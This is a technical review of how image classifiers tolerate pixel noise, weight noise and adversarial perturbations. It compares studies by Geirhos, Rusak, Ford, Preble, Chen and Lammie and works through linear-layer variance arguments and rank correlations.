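In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50s from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. A network trained on one distortion consistently outperformed people on that distortion. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Even when the training covered every distortion except one of these two noises, accuracy on the missing noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it directly.

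These failures are surprising because, by the linear argument, a network that withstands one kind of independent pixel noise should withstand another of equal strength. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got results much closer to that prediction in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding Gaussian noise to half the images in each batch and leaving the rest clean. The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severity levels.

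| Added training noise | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Fog | Contrast | Average of the 12 non-noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 27 | 24 | 46 | 39 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 58 | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian, five values of σ | 67 | 65 | 64 | 45 | 41 | 45.2 |
| Speckle | 55 | 58 | 49 | 46 | 41 | 44.6 |

Training with Gaussian noise roughly doubled accuracy on shot and impulse noise, neither of which was used in training, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Accuracy also improved on some other corruptions, especially glass blur and pixelation, but hardly changed on fog and contrast.

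The best single σ, 0.5, is stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Jacobson and colleagues similarly found that weight noise in training should slightly exceed the noise in the test. Rusak and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen σ is enough, but *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies σ to keep the network from memorising one noise strength. The table partly supports both choices. The single σ did better on the non-noise corruptions, while the five values did better on all three noises, although ImageNet-C uses the same five values for its Gaussian noise.

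Rusak and colleagues also measured how long a noise vector has to be before it changes the model's label for a typical picture. For the original ResNet-50, the median length was 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise, or an RMS change of about 0.10 per pixel value. After training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the lengths were 74.8 and 74.9. Tolerance to uniform noise therefore rose as much as tolerance to Gaussian noise, even though the training didn't include uniform noise.

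Shape can still matter if someone designs the noise to do harm. Rusak and colleagues trained a small generator to find the most damaging noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and that noise needed a length of only 16.2. The linear argument doesn't rule this out, because the generator can make a pixel's three colour values depend on each other, and the method doesn't force the noise to have mean zero.

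### Why the two studies disagree

Rusak and colleagues attribute the conflict to the "vastly higher noise severities" that Geirhos and colleagues used. This is true of much of the noise. Five of the eight salt-and-pepper settings change at least 35% of pixels, whereas ImageNet-C's strongest impulse noise changes 27%. Geirhos and colleagues also reduced the contrast of pictures to 30% before adding uniform noise, which makes the noise 3.3 times as strong relative to the picture. A standard deviation of 0.114 is then equivalent to one of 0.38 at full contrast, which is the top level of ImageNet-C.

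But strength can't be the whole explanation, because the training noise that worked best for Rusak and colleagues was also strong. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has an RMS size of about 0.35 after clipping. Salt-and-pepper noise reaches that size on ordinary full-contrast photographs when it changes about 36% of pixels, near the middle of the range Geirhos and colleagues used.

The training procedures differed in other ways. Rusak and colleagues started with a network that already recognised ordinary photographs, and half of their training pictures were clean. Geirhos and colleagues trained from random weights on about a fifth of the ImageNet pictures. They drew the noise level evenly from eight settings, so only about one picture in eight had no salt-and-pepper noise. A network trained this way can specialise in one kind of noise without losing much on its training task. Rusak and colleagues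 also tried training from scratch, which worked less well than continuing from a trained network.

Another pair of results supports the idea that the procedure matters. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports results for Inception v3, another CNN, trained from scratch with Gaussian noise of σ between 0 and 0.4 added to every picture. On test pictures with Gaussian noise added directly, this training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%. On the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same noise after light JPEG compression, accuracy rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. At level 5, the compression alone reduced the trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%.

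So this network's robustness didn't even transfer from Gaussian noise to slightly compressed Gaussian noise, possibly because compression correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels and the network had learned to rely on that noise being independent. When Rusak and colleagues continued training an Inception v3 with σ = 0.4 and half-clean batches, accuracy on the compressed files rose from 42.0% to 60.8%. The two training procedures therefore gave very different results even with the same architecture and maximum noise strength.

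### Noise inside the network

Training a network on noisy images may teach it to recognise the noise itself. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, avoided this by adding noise to a network's features instead of its pixels. In a small CNN that classifies 28×28 images of clothing, they recorded how a corruption changed the second convolutional layer's outputs and calculated the covariance of those changes. They then injected Gaussian noise with this covariance into the same layer and retrained only the later layers, using clean images.

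Injecting noise modelled on the test corruption raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on strong Gaussian noise and from 57% to 82% on strong impulse noise. Injecting noise with the same total variance but without the covariance structure raised accuracy to only 62% and 69%, respectively.

Preble and colleagues then tested whether injecting noise modelled on one corruption helped with others. Gaussian and impulse noise were largely interchangeable, and noise modelled on snow also helped with changes in brightness. Most other combinations gave little or no benefit.

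A linear layer shows why Gaussian and impulse noise should be interchangeable here. If the layer has weight matrix W and the pixel noise is independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise in the layer's outputs has covariance σ²WWᵀ, which doesn't depend on the shape of the noise distribution. Preble and colleagues scaled all the injected noise to the same total variance, which removes the effect of σ as well, so the two noises would have exactly the same covariance pattern. In the real network, pooling and nonlinear activation functions make the match approximate. Motion blur changes pixels according to the edges in the picture, so its pattern is different.

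This account fits the larger experiments too. Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise all disturb pixels nearly independently, so a network can learn to tolerate them together, but whether it does depends on its training. The evidence comes almost entirely from CNNs. Preble and colleagues also applied their method to a ViT but didn't test whether its robustness to one corruption transferred to others.

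### From random noise to worst-case noise

For a flat decision boundary at distance r from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−r/σ). Ford and colleagues turn this around to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate:

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1% of noisy copies of an image are misclassified at σ = 0.1, the nearest error should be 0.23 away from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, is 5.54 away, or 24 times as far. Occasional errors in noise are therefore enough to explain why there are errors very close to a clean image. If every model had a flat boundary near a given image, random and worst-case noise would rank the models identically on that image.

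To test the prediction, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a model misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each image, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For several CNNs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images were close to the predicted line. In one example, the model classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack can miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits.

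A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the boundary. If the model misclassifies a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to distances from noisy pictures, so estimating the distance from the clean picture still requires assuming a flat boundary.

One network that Ford and colleagues tested violates this assumption. It was adversarially trained to classify handwritten digits and apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes any change too small to cross the threshold. This protects it from small attacks but not from larger random changes. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% under 20% pepper noise, compared with 81.4%.

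On natural images, adversarial training can raise or lower accuracy under random noise. On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that it raised accuracy under speckle noise from 62.8% to 81.8%. On ImageNet, Rusak and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was less accurate under Gaussian noise than an ordinary one (20.5% against 29.3%). Adversarial training had also reduced its clean accuracy to 60.5%, but this doesn't fully explain the result, since the network also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy under noise (34% against 39%). In both studies, adversarial training made networks much less accurate under fog and low contrast, which fits the frequency account of why protection against fine-grained noise can make networks more vulnerable to other corruptions.

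Training with random noise gives moderate protection against attacks. When Rusak and colleagues allowed an attacker a perturbation of length about 0.12, their noise-trained ResNet-50 was 49.0% accurate, compared with 41.1% for the original and 58.1% for the adversarially trained network. Preble and colleagues found that injected noise modelled on Gaussian pixel noise protected their small CNN from attacks about as well as noise modelled on the attacks.

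Kindermans and Staats (2022) suggest a reason for this protection in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. On an artificial visual task with known correct answers, they found adversarial errors almost everywhere. When they limited the attacker to pictures the task could produce, these errors fell by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Many attacks therefore seem to exploit directions in which the training pictures never vary, and random noise adds variation in some of those directions.

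The link between robustness to random or natural corruptions and robustness to adversarial attacks is too weak to predict how CNNs and transformers will rank on one from how they rank on the other. Gu and colleagues found that DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50 to randomly corrupted patches but less robust to an adversarial patch. *RobustART* found the opposite, with transformers less robust than CNNs to natural corruptions but more robust to adversarial ones. Neither result contradicts Ford and colleagues, whose formula covers Gaussian noise and whole-image attacks of limited norm.

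### From noisy pixels to noisy weights

A single linear layer, y = Wx, shows how pixel noise and weight noise are related. Output i is the dot product of the input x and Wᵢ, the ith row of W. As in the linear classifier, independent pixel noise with standard deviation σ adds a variance of σ²‖Wᵢ‖² to this output, so the damage depends on the size of the weights. Independent weight noise with the same σ adds σ²‖x‖², which depends on the size of the input instead.

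Here are two rows of weights that give the same output for the input x = (1, 1):

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output without noise | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of the output, pixel noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of the output, weight noise with σ = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation of the output, weight noise of 10% of the row's RMS weight | 0.14 | 0.32 |

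The second row of weights is more sensitive than the first to pixel noise but equally sensitive to weight noise of a fixed size. This difference between the two perturbations disappears when the weight noise is relative. If its standard deviation is a fraction k of the row's RMS weight, or k‖Wᵢ‖/√n, the output variance is k²‖Wᵢ‖²‖x‖²/n. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of k times the RMS pixel value gives the same variance. A ranking under pixel noise could therefore agree with a ranking under relative weight noise and disagree with one under fixed weight noise.

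This equality holds for one output of one layer, but a classifier compares several outputs. If two dog breeds have similar rows of weights, pixel noise shifts both scores by similar amounts, so it mostly cancels when the classifier compares them. The difference between the scores has variance σ²‖Wᵢ − Wⱼ‖² under pixel noise. Weight noise is independent for each row, so under weight noise the variance is 2σ²‖x‖².

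Depth is another reason robustness to pixel noise and robustness to weight noise can differ. Pixel noise enters once, at the input, while weight noise enters at every layer. A deep network could therefore handle noisy images well and still be fragile to weight noise.

### Training for flat minima

A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise its training loss. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, tested whether flatter minima also improve accuracy on corrupted images. They trained a ResNet, a ViT and an MLP-Mixer on ImageNet, each with and without sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat minima. An MLP-Mixer cuts the picture into patches like a ViT but mixes them with small fully connected networks instead of attention. Chen et al. then measured each network's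 training loss, averaged over 1,000 draws of Gaussian weight noise.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Training loss | Training loss with weight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5% | 50.0% | 0.86 | 2.39 |
| ResNet-152, SAM | 79.3% | 52.2% | 0.90 | 2.16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6% | 46.6% | 0.65 | 6.66 |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 79.9% | 56.5% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4% | 33.8% | 0.45 | 7.78 |
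| Mixer-B/16, SAM | 77.4% | 48.8% | 0.97 | 1.01 |

For the ViT, SAM nearly eliminated the effect of the weight noise and raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 9.9 points. Clean accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, so retention improved from 62% to 71%. The Mixer also gained a lot on both measures, while the ResNet gained only a little. This is reasonable evidence that one training method can improve tolerance of both weight noise and image corruptions.

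It doesn't establish that the first improvement causes the second. SAM may improve the features in general, and the six networks rank in the same order by clean accuracy as by ImageNet-C accuracy. SAM also enlarged the weights, so if the noise had a fixed standard deviation, it was weaker relative to the weights in the SAM networks. The weights of a ViT and a ResNet may also differ in size, so the table can't show that a ViT is inherently more fragile to weight noise. Also, most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C aren't noise.

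### Noisy hardware and adversarial pictures

Weight noise can also protect a network from attacks on its input. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, ran a ResNet-based CNN for CIFAR-10 on a phase-change memory chip. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct prediction. Training with weight noise made attacks less successful even when the network then ran in ordinary, noise-free arithmetic. Running it on the chip reduced their success further but lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points.

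Lammie and colleagues simulated the chip to separate errors in the weights from noise added to each layer's output. When they scaled both to reduce accuracy by 5%, the output noise gave more protection. They suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input, as in the σ²‖x‖² formula, while the output noise had a fixed size.

This protection probably doesn't extend to random pixel noise. Random errors on the chip disrupt an attack because the attacker tunes the perturbation to one exact network, and random pixel noise isn't tuned to any network. In the linear layer, the variances from pixel noise and weight noise add up, so a noisy chip should make a noisy picture harder to classify. This prediction is untested because the chip results cover only attacks.

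### Ranking the same models under both kinds of noise

The six networks that Chen and colleagues tested may be the closest published approximation to a ranking of the same CNNs and ViTs under both weight and input noise. A rank correlation shows how well two such rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, it is

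1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Across the six networks, loss under weight noise and ImageNet-C accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.83. A random ordering would give a correlation at least this high only 3% of the time, but the six networks are three architectures trained in two ways, so they aren't independent. Clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 1 with ImageNet-C accuracy, so these data give no sign that tolerance of weight noise adds predictive value beyond clean accuracy.

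Combining separate studies doesn't settle whether robustness to one perturbation predicts robustness to another. Read and colleagues found Swin-T more fragile than ResNet-50 on simulated memory, and Bai and colleagues found DeiT-S better than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. The apparent negative correlation may come from comparing different transformers, since Swin did much worse than DeiT on ImageNet-C.

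A high correlation among many models with similar clean accuracy would suggest a common cause, such as larger margins between classes. An engineer could then use a quick test on noisy images to choose candidates for an analog chip. The correlation should also hold within each family, because if every ViT beat every CNN under both kinds of noise, the overall correlation would be high even if the order within each family were random.

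A low correlation would suggest that the two kinds of robustness depend on different properties, as the linear layer allows, and that neither test can replace the other. But imprecise measurements could also lower the correlation. Suppose each test were repeated with newly trained copies of the models, and the new scores correlated with the first set at only 0.7. Then even if the two kinds of robustness were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation between them would be only about 0.7.
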